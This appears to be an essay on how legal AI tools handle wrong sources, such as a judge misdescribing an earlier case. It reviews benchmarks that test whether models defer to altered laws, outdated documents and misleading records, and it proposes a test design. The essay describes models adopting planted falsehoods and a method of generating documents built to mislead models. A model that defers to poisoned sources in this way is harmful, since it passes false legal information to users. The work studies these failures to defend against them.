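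The reply is somewhat convincing when the user is a lawyer who pays for Westlaw, can open case A with one click, and knows what a motion to dismiss is. Consumer chatbots have no such professional between them and the user. If a company sells one product to law firms and offers another to the public, the public one needs to give more cautious answers, although companies usually give paying customers the better model.

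## Whether language models notice that a source is wrong

An AI company can warn users about a wrong source only if a person or a program finds the error. The cheapest way to find it would be to use the language model that already reads the source to write the answer. If a model can detect that opinion B has case A backwards, the company could instruct it to warn the user, and sharing responsibility would cost the company little. The faithfulness view would also become harder to defend, because it would still give full marks to a tool that could have warned the tenant but repeated the sentence. If models can't detect the error, a person has to open case A to check, or other software has to fetch it.

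A model might detect the mistake from what it learned about case A in training, or from a conflict between the two opinions if it is given both. Researchers have tested both situations, but apparently never with a judge's false account of an earlier case.

### Altered EU laws

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models that could check a wrong text only against their own memory. Their benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The acts date from 1953 to 2025. Each model answered the questions with no documents, then with the two real acts, and then with altered versions of them.

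Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the alterations under instructions to lead the reader toward a wrong answer without stating one, in text that still read like genuine law. One question was which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the quota rules for saithe, but herring stayed under an older one. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause covering all fishing voyages completed after publication, and moves the herring provisions. A reader would naturally conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

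| Model | No documents (KR) | Correct documents (KG) | Altered documents (KC) | Citation Sycophancy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 8.7% |
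| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 2.9% |

Six of the seven models scored below 25% on the altered documents, which is worse than random guessing, even though the prompt had told them to use the texts "when they are relevant and reliable" and to watch for misleading details. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 92.5% to 13.4%. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell to 35.7% when only a fifth of the material was altered.

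The last column measures how much a model defers to a misleading text. (Sycophancy usually means agreeing too readily with the user, but here the model agrees with a document.) The index is

$$\text{CSI} = 1 - \frac{KG - KC}{1 - KC}$$

For GPT-OSS 120B this gives

$$1 - \frac{0.925 - 0.134}{1 - 0.134} \approx 0.087$$

or 8.7%. Despite the name, a lower score means more deference.

The index simplifies to (1 − KG)/(1 − KC), the model's error rate with correct documents divided by its error rate with altered ones. A model that misreads more correct documents therefore scores higher, which makes the index less informative than it looks and explains most of Llama's apparent resistance. If Llama had read the real acts as well as GPT-OSS 120B did, its index would have been 11% instead of 46.9%, even with the same results on the altered acts.

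Two related indices separate the effects of correct and altered documents. In simplified form, the Grounding Inefficiency Index is (1 − KG)/(1 − KR), the error rate with correct documents divided by the error rate from memory. It is 20% for GPT-OSS 120B, so correct documents removed about four fifths of the model's errors. The Parametric Override Index is (1 − KR)/(1 − KC), the error rate from memory divided by the error rate with altered documents. It is 43% for the same model, so altered documents more than doubled its errors. Multiplying the two indices gives the Citation Sycophancy Index, which therefore combines a good property, making fewer errors with correct documents, with a bad one, making more errors with altered documents.

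Molfetta and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusions that larger models defer more and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. The two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same on altered documents despite a sixfold difference in size, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one. On a matching test with altered medical texts, four of the seven models scored lower than they had in law.

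It is also unclear how much a model could have noticed. A lawyer who received only the altered fishing regulation would probably choose the same wrong answer, and on the faithfulness view that answer would be correct. The format gave the models four options and no way to report that a text looked suspicious. Multiple choice has its own oddities too. On ordinary law exam questions, models often did better when they saw the options without the question than when "None of the provided options is correct" replaced the right answer. (A fourth measure, the Artifact Exploitation Index, tries to capture this reliance on patterns in the options.)

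Still, the models could sometimes have detected that the text was wrong. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 13.4% with the altered text. So on at least 49% of the questions, it answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the altered text. Some of those correct answers were surely lucky guesses, but hardly all of them.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran the OpenAI and Google ones with little reasoning before each answer. The study therefore shows that a plausible false text could override what those models had learned, but not how often a current legal tool would make the same mistake.

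### A false fact in a lawyer's argument

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct record to check against. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, tests AI agents that must make a decision using other people's material. In the court part, the agent plays a judge and writes a ruling in one of 120 real Supreme Court cases. It can open files containing the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments.

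The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's argument and left the case record correct. The changed fact was usually the lower court's decision, which makes this the closest existing test to the mistake in opinion B. Eight models ruled on each case with the error in the argument of the side that had actually won, and again with it in the losing side's argument, under both a basic prompt and one that listed a judge's duties.

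| What the ruling did with the false fact | Basic prompt | Prompt listing duties |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as true | 3% | 3% |
| Named the error and rejected it | 9% | 25% |
| Stated the true fact without mentioning the error | 86% | 70% |
| Did not address the fact | 2% | 3% |

Models adopted the false fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) across both prompts. Two GLM models and one Qwen model wrote 81 of those 111 rulings.

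Most rulings got the fact right without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. That is good enough for deciding the case, but a research tool that did the same would correctly tell the tenant what happened in case A without mentioning the mistake in opinion B. Later readers of opinion B would be no better off, and neither the publisher nor the court would learn about the mistake. A ruling that doesn't mention the lawyer's error also gives no evidence that the model noticed the conflict, since the model may have copied the fact from the record.

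The duties in the longer prompt included judging arguments by "legal merit and record evidence" but not pointing out false statements. Even so, Claude Opus 5 pointed out the error in 84% of its rulings under that prompt, up from 53%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 10% to 47% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1% to 28%, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at zero. A direct instruction to report errors might work better and would be easy to test.

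The 2.9% figure probably makes the models look better at checking than they are. The researchers had changed what the lower court held, and they told the models to begin with the procedural history, including that holding. The models may also have known these Supreme Court cases from training. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish checking the record from remembering the case.

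The labels are also uncertain, because another model assigned nearly all of them. Three people relabeled a sample of 100 rulings, and a majority confirmed only five of the 15 adoptions the model had labeled, so the true adoption rate may be lower still. The increase in explicit correction remained with two of the three people's labels but disappeared with the third's.

Another part of RI-Bench is relevant to the idea that a tool should keep the words "According to opinion B" in its answer. Models playing the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote reports from witnesses' evidence. In 39% of the cases where they cited a claim under test, they dropped both limitations the witness had attached to it. The human labels for this part disagreed so widely that the exact rate means little, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model will keep a source's qualifications in its answer.

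### Why the two results differ

One study's model followed a false text about 87% of the time and the other's did so 3% of the time, but the studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict.

| | LEGAL-LINK-EU | RI-Bench, court part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version available | Only in the model's memory | In the case file |
| Where the error was | In the legislation itself | In one side's argument |
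| Kind of error | Changes designed to mislead by implication | One checkable false fact |
| Models | 2025 or earlier, some with limited reasoning | 2026, medium reasoning |
| Recall of the true answer | 44% to 71% correct without documents | Probably common, but not measured |
| Form of the answer | One of four letters | A written ruling |

Having the correct record seems likely to matter most, since a model can't compare a source with a document it doesn't have. But no study has varied these features one at a time with legal sources. The closest study uses internet standards called RFCs, numbered technical documents that replace one another much as statutes do.

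In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check answers that cited a standard that had been replaced by a newer one. The models saw a summary of both standards, without any sentence announcing the replacement. Some also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

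| Model | Caught with both texts and no record | Caught when the record said "in force" | Caught when a warning said the record was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

So a model can be given the evidence and still miss an error that it would have caught without the record. The accurate wording "no replacement recorded" did not reliably help either. This matters for citators because KeyCite put no flag on most cases in the LexisNexis sample. If a legal tool passes "no negative treatment found" to its model, the model may stop checking whether the opinions conflict.

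Models may follow whichever source looks most official. That would explain the results of all three studies: the official record was right and the lawyer was wrong in RI-Bench, while the official source was wrong in both the test with RFCs and LEGAL-LINK-EU. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Shah and colleagues are careful not to claim that models generally defer to records. If it is right, opinion B is a hard case, because a court's published opinion looks more trustworthy than a lawyer's argument. Case A looks just as official, though, so a tool that retrieved both would at least give the model grounds to question opinion B.

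When told that the record was incomplete, every model but Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it trusted the record. A legal tool that did the same would attach needless warnings to good law, and lawyers who saw enough of them would stop reading them.

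When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" as a reason the models could give, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 hidden errors, while the other three models each chose it for three or fewer. Some failures to report errors may therefore come from reply formats that give models no way to express doubt, which a developer can fix quickly. Most of the failures in this test had some other cause.

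### Genuine documents that are out of date

A source can mislead a model without anyone altering it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, 100 of them about law. The researchers first asked each question without documents. They then added a document based on a real official source that supported the old answer, and measured

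$$P = \frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong}}{\text{questions answered correctly without documents}}$$

The measure includes only questions the model had already answered correctly, so the errors it counts aren't explained by the model not knowing the answer. An outdated document overturned 30% of these correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers might naturally add such an instruction to make a tool more faithful to its sources, so trying to raise groundedness scores may make this problem worse.

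Outdated documents also misled better models. Of the 83 medical questions GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, it no longer got 74 right after reading one outdated document for each. Its legal sample was too small to calculate a useful rate. The older open models were misled most in medicine, less in law, and least in software.

A second experiment used 50 documents with a known expiry date and changed only the date of the question, so the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. Dates alone changed the models' answers only modestly. But when the prompt stated when the old document had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47 cases when the researchers gave this information in a sentence and in all 50 when they gave it in a table. With only the dates, these two models seldom worked out that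 the old document no longer applied.

Another approach is to keep outdated text away from the model. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. In one, a tenant sends an email in February 2025 objecting to the landlord's notice of termination. The objection is valid because the law had stopped requiring a handwritten signature on January 1. Models without a search tool did badly when the law had changed after their training. Two systems that worked out the date of the events and searched only the versions of the statutes in force at that time did much better. Models using ordinary web search were less dependable and tended to apply new law to old events.

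Filtering by date suits statutes because each version has a start and end date. It would not catch the error in opinion B, because the sentence about case A was already false when the judge wrote it.

### Reading that a case has been overruled

With case law, a tool can't state when a decision stopped applying until someone discovers that a later court has overruled it. Editors at Westlaw and Lexis do this now. If models could do it reliably, free tools could have something like a citator, and publishers could use models to look for overruled decisions their editors had failed to flag.

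In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. In every pair, a majority of the Court had expressly overruled the earlier case, so the set leaves out the implied overrulings that lawyers argue about. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words. They had to name every case it overruled, confirm that it had overruled a particular case, and reject the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

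| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The two best models failed differently on the middle task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. GPT-5 did so for only three, but for 55 it wrongly denied that one case had overruled the other. In a research tool, Gemini's "unknown" answers would annoy a lawyer, but GPT-5 would present some overruled cases as good law.

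Older opinions were harder for the models. GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of the opinions issued since 1954 but only 35% of those issued before 1882, a group of just 17. One weaker model listed a 1925 case as overruled by a 1914 decision.

The perfect scores in the last column mean little, because a model can reject the reverse claim from the two dates alone. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about pairs in which the later case discusses the earlier one and leaves it standing, so a model that answered yes to every plausible pair would have got a perfect score on the middle task, and the test can't show how many false alarms a tool would raise.

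Courts can also weaken a case without overruling it, by distinguishing it or criticizing its reasoning. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could tell these treatments apart. It used the 239 case pairs from Hellyer's comparison of commercial citators for which the text of the later case was available.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad labels, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest with the full set of finer ones, at 67.7%. The 79.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%. That label was correct for 156 of the pairs.

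The most serious label was "invalidated", which covers overruled and reversed cases. Gemini missed nine of these 30 cases (30%). Because ordinary accuracy treats every mistake alike, Demir and Canbaz also score the labels from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case and average the size of the errors. Calling an overruled case neutral is a four-point error, while calling it criticized is a one-point error. The lowest average error was about 0.4 points. The average can be low even when a few answers are disastrously wrong, so a buyer would also want the number of missed overrulings.

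One mistake from this benchmark is relevant to opinion B. A court had corrected a party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, and a model reported that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. The model detected a correction but misidentified what was being corrected. A tool that checks one court's account of another court's decision has to distinguish the decision itself from the party's description of it and the judge's own view.

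*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on paragraphs in which the correct citation had been replaced with a citation to another case, where one of the two cases distinguished or criticized the other. Models found these swaps hard to judge. The two cases share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a search tool is also likely to confuse them.

Giving a model web search does not necessarily help. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 everyday claims about Supreme Court law, each marked as supported, refuted or overruled. On the 500 test claims, GPT-4o classified 60.0% correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%. GPT-4o is an old model. Only 43 of the test claims were marked overruled, and Putta and colleagues report no separate score for them.

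Nobody seems to have published results for the 2026 models on the overruling or treatment benchmarks, and those models would probably do better. The main evidence that current models can recognize a conflict comes from RI-Bench, where the task pointed them to the disputed fact. Developers of a search tool for public defenders were unwilling to rely on automatic detection of overturned cases, which *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls "an active and unresolved research problem". They chose to search past briefs and internal guidance, which includes lawyers' alerts about overturned cases, instead of all state and federal case law.

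## Whether citation checking catches wrong sources, and how to test for it

If the model that reads opinion B probably won't object to it, a developer can add a citation checker, a separate program that runs afterwards. It looks up each authority in a brief or an AI answer and flags anything that seems wrong. Three studies from 2026 test language models on parts of this job, covering invented cases, misquotations and false descriptions, but none includes a source that is itself wrong.

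### Errors planted in real briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a benchmark built from 1,300 short passages. A thousand come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and the researchers planted errors in half of these passages. The other 300 are statements written by language models about what a case held. The researchers checked those by hand and found only 42 correct.

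The agents received the passages and could search the web and the free CourtListener database, then open the opinions they found. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents caught.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Made up the volume and page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Paired one case's name with another's citation | 100% | 83.8% |
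| Wrong page | Changed the page number within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Swapped one or two words for synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered what the court held | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, the GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision), which gives an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Code found fewer errors, with 62.8% recall, but its precision was 76.1%, for an F1 of 68.8%. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer checking one important brief might accept GPT-5's false alarms in order to catch more errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

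Some of the mistakes came from missing data. The test passages cited 132 real authorities that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds of them as errors, the GPT-5 agent a quarter, and Claude Code about a tenth. Missing page numbers also lowered every agent's score on wrong-page errors. GPT-5 still scored 52.8%, well above the 18.2% in the earlier summary by Liu and colleagues.

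The GPT-5 agent averaged 15.3 steps per passage, and half of the passages contained two citations or fewer. It reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of passages, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it this way would take thousands of steps.

### Claims checked against a full opinion

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) gives a model the full text of a decision, so that no searching is needed, and asks whether the decision supports a claim. Its benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim imitates an explanatory parenthetical, the short note that lawyers put after a citation and often begin with "holding" or "finding". The cited decision supports a quarter of the claims and contradicts half, and the remaining quarter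 add something that the decision doesn't contain.

Of the seven models, Gemini 3 Flash did best, labeling 97% of the claims correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, at 81%. Gemini 3 Flash also seems to have written the claims, which may have helped it.

The most dangerous error for a lawyer is false support, where the model approves a claim that the decision does not back up. The false support rate was 3.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19.2% for Llama. All seven models were better at detecting contradictions than omissions. Overall, they approved 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims that it did not address. They had the most trouble with claims that the court had discussed a precedent it never mentioned.

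Some models also relied on information from outside the source. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law without explaining what that section prohibits. The test claim correctly described the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Because the decision doesn't include that description, the correct label was "not found", but models frequently chose "supported".

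Demir and Canbaz reasonably treat this as a failure to stick to the text, but the same behavior could be useful with opinion B. A model that recalled case A might reject the false sentence about it, and a benchmark like PARCEL would count that rejection as an error. Training a checker to do well on PARCEL could therefore make it worse at detecting wrong sources.

### When the right holding is missing

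Only eight PARCEL claims fooled all seven models, which suggests that one model could catch another's mistakes. Demir tried this in *Commit or Abstain*, using an older dataset called CaseHOLD. Each of its 5,314 test items is a passage from an opinion that cites an earlier case, with the judge's description of that case removed. The model has to pick the original description from five options. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the original description with one of a different case and made "none of these" the correct answer.

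Six generative models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of those items. Demir also tested four decision models, a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items. But it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one, while the generative models did so in at most 8%.

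Asking a model for a confidence rating doesn't solve the problem. In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in the holdings it picked when none was correct.

Requiring two models to agree worked better. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong citation for 18.4% of questions and sent 3.0% to a person for review even though the right holding was among the options. Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity chose the same option. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose to 12.7%.

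Whether this is worth doing depends on *k*, the cost of a wrong citation measured in needless reviews. The two methods cost the same when

$$18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7$$

$$k = \frac{12.7 - 3.0}{18.4 - 9.4} = \frac{9.7}{9.0} \approx 1.08$$

The second model is worth using if a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a needless review. If it costs ten times as much, the total cost per 100 questions falls from the equivalent of 187 needless reviews to about 107. Demir knows of no estimate of this ratio, *k*, for legal research, but it can probably be far above 1.1, given the penalties in *Farris*. The calculation leaves out reviews of items where the right holding really was missing. A firm has to pay for those too, so its break-even point would be somewhat higher.

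### The answer keys trust the opinions

All three benchmarks decide what is correct by looking at a document that could itself be wrong.

| Benchmark | What settles whether an answer is right | Result for a claim copied from opinion B |
|---|---|---|
| LePhantomCite | The brief as the lawyer originally wrote it, with a few corrections | Sound, if the brief cites B |
| PARCEL | The full text of the cited decision | Supported |
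| *Commit or Abstain* | What the citing judge wrote about the earlier case | Correct |

CaseHOLD is the most striking example because its answer key consists of sentences like the one in opinion B. If opinion B were in the dataset, "denied" would be the right answer about case A, and a model that picked "granted" would lose a mark. PARCEL has a similar problem because some of its claims concern how the New York court treated an earlier case, which the model never sees.

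Liu and colleagues reviewed the GPT-5 agent's apparent false alarms about invented cases, wrong names and misquotations, and found that more than ten were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. They corrected the answer key, but did not review the agent's apparent false alarms about content in the same way. If a lawyer in 2015 misdescribed a real case and the agent flagged it, the benchmark may still count that as the agent's mistake.

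Requiring two models to agree doesn't help much with source errors either. It catches errors when the models make different mistakes, but two models given the same false sentence will probably both repeat it.

These checkers could catch the error in opinion B if someone ran them on opinion B itself, as though it were a lawyer's brief. The checker would open case A and compare the ruling with the judge's description. The GPT-5 agent caught 83.2% of planted errors on this task, and the CorMedix opinion's account of *Dang v. Amarin* is the same kind of error. A publisher could check every new opinion this way before its AI tool starts quoting from it. With GPT-5's precision, editors would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every two real errors, and probably more, because judges' opinions should contain fewer errors than the benchmark. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this.

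### How accurate are citators?

Citation checkers that rely on CourtListener also can't show whether a case is still good law, because the site doesn't record that. Checking this requires a citator, and citators are sometimes wrong too.

The main independent study of citators is still Paul Hellyer's from 2018. He found that Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg's BCite often disagree, and he read the cases to decide which was right. He counted a failure when a citator missed negative treatment or described it wrongly. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives the failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. Hellyer's sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. According to a review on Jotwell, every citator mislabeled at least one of them, one mislabeled three, and such mistakes led to labeling errors in other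 cases.

These rates are old and come from a narrow sample of later references to 73 Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984. They also cover only relationships that at least one citator had marked as negative, so Hellyer could not count any that all three had missed. The same limitation affects LexisNexis' *Shepard's Comparison Study* (2026). It found that Shepard's and KeyCite identify overruled and reversed cases at nearly the same rate, but both could have missed some of the same cases.

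*The Citator Gap*, a law library post from Hunter's Query, explains that citators also might show no warning for a case that relied on another case a court had since overruled. In a Washington State example from Gallagher Law Library (2018), *Weiss v. Lonnquist* applied a rule that workers could not sue for wrongful discharge if they had another adequate remedy. The state's supreme court abandoned the rule in 2015 and named three cases that had developed it, but did not mention *Weiss*.

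Both publishers now try to catch this. Westlaw puts an orange symbol on *Weiss*, and Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* explains that the service also marks the affected paragraphs. LexisNexis (2025) describes a similar "At Risk" signal, which now also appears in its AI assistant. Such a signal could have warned users about the abortion answer that relied on *Reynolds* for the old *Casey* test. It would not help with opinion B, which gets case A's outcome wrong, because these signals show whether a case is still good law, and no court has overruled case A.

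AI citators are newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from the organizations that build them. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (2025) describes a test by the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. The test used about 1,000 Supreme Court records, including 149 overruled opinions, and gave each model the sentences around a citation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find more than 90% of the overrulings with an F1 score above 80%. Mistral Large was the only model with precision above 80%, so Claude's precision must have been between 67% and 80%. This means that between a fifth and a third of the cases Claude labeled overruled had not been overruled. The project needed better data to make further progress, and Free Law Project's *Citator Annotation Updates* (2025) reports that experts had completed a first round of labels for about 1,300 citations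 from lower federal courts and state courts.

Filevine, a legal software company, released a citator in 2026 that doesn't rely only on citations. A user highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software searches for other opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite the first one. Language models then look for conflicts. This could find a decision that contradicts an older one without naming it, which a citator that only follows citations would miss. Filevine reports that its tool caught all 14 such conflicts in one set of cases, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none.

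The company chose conflicts that its rivals' designs can't easily detect, which makes that result less surprising. TechBuzz News (2026) also reports that the early figures came from small internal tests. Checking one passage at a time has a drawback too. The product manager told Legal Tech Monitor that a lawyer who checks one holding might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another issue.

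The company also ran a separate checking tool on 68 filings in which courts had found problems. The tool flagged 38.2% of 2,073 citations for a lawyer to review and rated 8.4% severe. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* acknowledges that the number of errors the tool missed can't be calculated without a fully labeled dataset. Filevine's citator might well bring up case A when a user highlights the sentence in opinion B, since both concern the same kind of claim, but there seems to be no published test of whether it does.

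### Designing a test with planted source errors

A better test would include sources that are wrong in known ways. The tester needs to limit the tools to a fixed set of documents, with no access to the web. Otherwise a tool might find a news article about the error, and two tools might use different documents.

Each test item starts with a question, a source that appears to answer it, and the authority that shows whether the source is right. For opinion B, that authority is case A. The tester makes four versions by varying whether the source is sound or wrong and whether the authority is in the collection or missing. The user's question is the same in all four and does not mention that anything might be wrong.

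The four kinds of source error need different treatment.

| Source error | What the tester does | What exposes the error | Best answer when the tool can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge misreports another case | Reverses the outcome in a later opinion's description | The earlier case | The true outcome, with a note about the false description |
| The law has changed since | Leaves the old source alone and adds a later decision or amendment | The later decision or amendment | The current rule and the date it changed |
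| The publisher's summary or flag is mistaken | Rewrites a headnote or changes a citator symbol | The opinion, or the decision behind the flag | What the court held, with a note about the summary or flag |
| The court misread the law, and its decision binds | Adds an appeals court opinion that misreads a statute | The statute | The binding rule, with a note on who could change it |

The last row is there to fail any tool that replaces the binding rule with its own reading of the statute.

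A tester who hides the authority that exposes the error also has to remove any correct description of case A from other opinions. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they planted an invented case in a brief, changing every mention of it so that a model could not spot the fake by comparing them.

The model's memory is harder to remove. In Demir's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74% of the time when given only the case's citation. A tool might therefore get case A right without opening it, at least if the case is well known. Testers can use obscure or invented cases, and first ask each question without any documents to see whether the model can answer it from memory. They should also include some real errors, such as those in the withdrawn CorMedix opinion, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones judges make.

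Research outside law suggests other conditions to vary. Shah and colleagues found that an official-looking record misled models tested on internet standards, so a legal test should show a reassuring citator symbol on some items and not on others. Ahmed and colleagues found that prompt wording strongly affected how often models accepted outdated documents, so testers should also use the commercial product's real instructions.

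A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. Demir cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, where reasoning training sometimes made models worse at declining questions they could not answer. He also cites a medical study in which most models struggled to recognize that the correct answer was missing from the options.

### Scoring the answers

Someone who doesn't know which version the tool saw should put each answer into one of these groups:

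- **Adoption:** the answer presents the false statement as fact.
- **Correction:** the answer gives the true position and points out the error in the source.
- **Silent correction:** the answer gives the true position without mentioning the error, as most rulings in RI-Bench did.
- **Warning:** the answer attributes the statement to the source and makes clear that the tool has not confirmed it.
- **Abstention:** the answer leaves that point open.

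A false alarm is an unnecessary correction, warning or abstention when the source is sound and the authority that confirms it is available.

When case A is missing, a warning is appropriate whether or not opinion B is right, because the tool cannot check. The tool should therefore warn equally often about the sound and false versions. If it warns much more often about the false version, either the model learned case A in training or the tester's edit left a clue in the text. Testers can check for these problems by comparing the two warning rates.

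Here are invented results for a tool that answers 100 questions about misreported cases in all four versions:

| Answer | False source, case A available | False source, case A missing | Sound source, case A available | Sound source, case A missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the source as fact | 30 | 70 | 92 | 71 |
| Corrects it openly | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrects it silently | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
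| Warns | 10 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Abstains | 5 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Adding case A to the collection lowers the adoption rate from 70% to 30%, but the tool still repeats the false statement in 30 of the 100 answers where it could have found the truth. The test should also record which documents the tool opened, so that its developers can tell whether it failed to retrieve case A in those 30 answers or retrieved it and repeated the false statement despite the conflict. The false alarm rate is 8%, from the one wrong correction, five warnings and two abstentions in the third column.

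Because most sources are sound, even an 8% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the tool answers 10,000 questions, case A or its equivalent is always available, and 1% of the answers depend on a false description. The 1% is a guess, because nobody has measured it. The tool would check 100 false sources and 9,900 sound ones.

$$\text{useful alerts} = 100 \times 0.55 = 55$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 9{,}900 \times 0.08 = 792$$

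Only about 6.5% of the alerts would point to a real error, so lawyers might soon learn to ignore them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise that share to about 36%, but it wouldn't catch more errors.

Even the version with an 8% rate could be worth using. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the 847 alerts would take about 282 hours, or five hours for each error found. Checking all 10,000 answers would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 33 hours per error. But the full check would find all 100 errors, including the 30 that the tool adopted and the 15 that it corrected silently.

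A hundred questions are enough for a rough estimate of adoption, since a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. They are too few to distinguish a 1% false alarm rate from a 3% one, so a real test should have several times as many sound sources as false ones.

Testers should report results separately for each kind of source error, because an average would hide differences between them. A tool with an excellent citator could do very well on changed law and still repeat every misreported case.

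### Tracing a statement to its source

Until someone runs such a test, reviewers have to assume that a tool may repeat its sources' mistakes. They can use the same method whether they are lawyers, court clerks or careful self-represented litigants.

1. **Find the statement that matters.** Pick out each statement that would change the advice or the argument if it were false. For the tenant, this is the statement that the court in case A let the claim go ahead.

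2. **Work out who could have made it true.** Only the court in case A could decide the motion in case A. A filing deadline comes from a statute or court rule, even if the tool cites an opinion that mentions it. If the cited source is merely describing someone else's decision, follow its citation back, and keep going until you reach the court, legislature or agency that made the decision.

3. **Read that source.** Read the opinion itself, not the headnote, and continue as far as the ruling. Check that the words come from the majority and that the judge isn't summarizing one side's argument. In one of the filings that Filevine examined, a lawyer wrote that an appeals court had ruled against "100% healed" policies, which keep employees off work until they recover completely. The phrase appeared in the opinion only because the plaintiff had asked to return to full duty.

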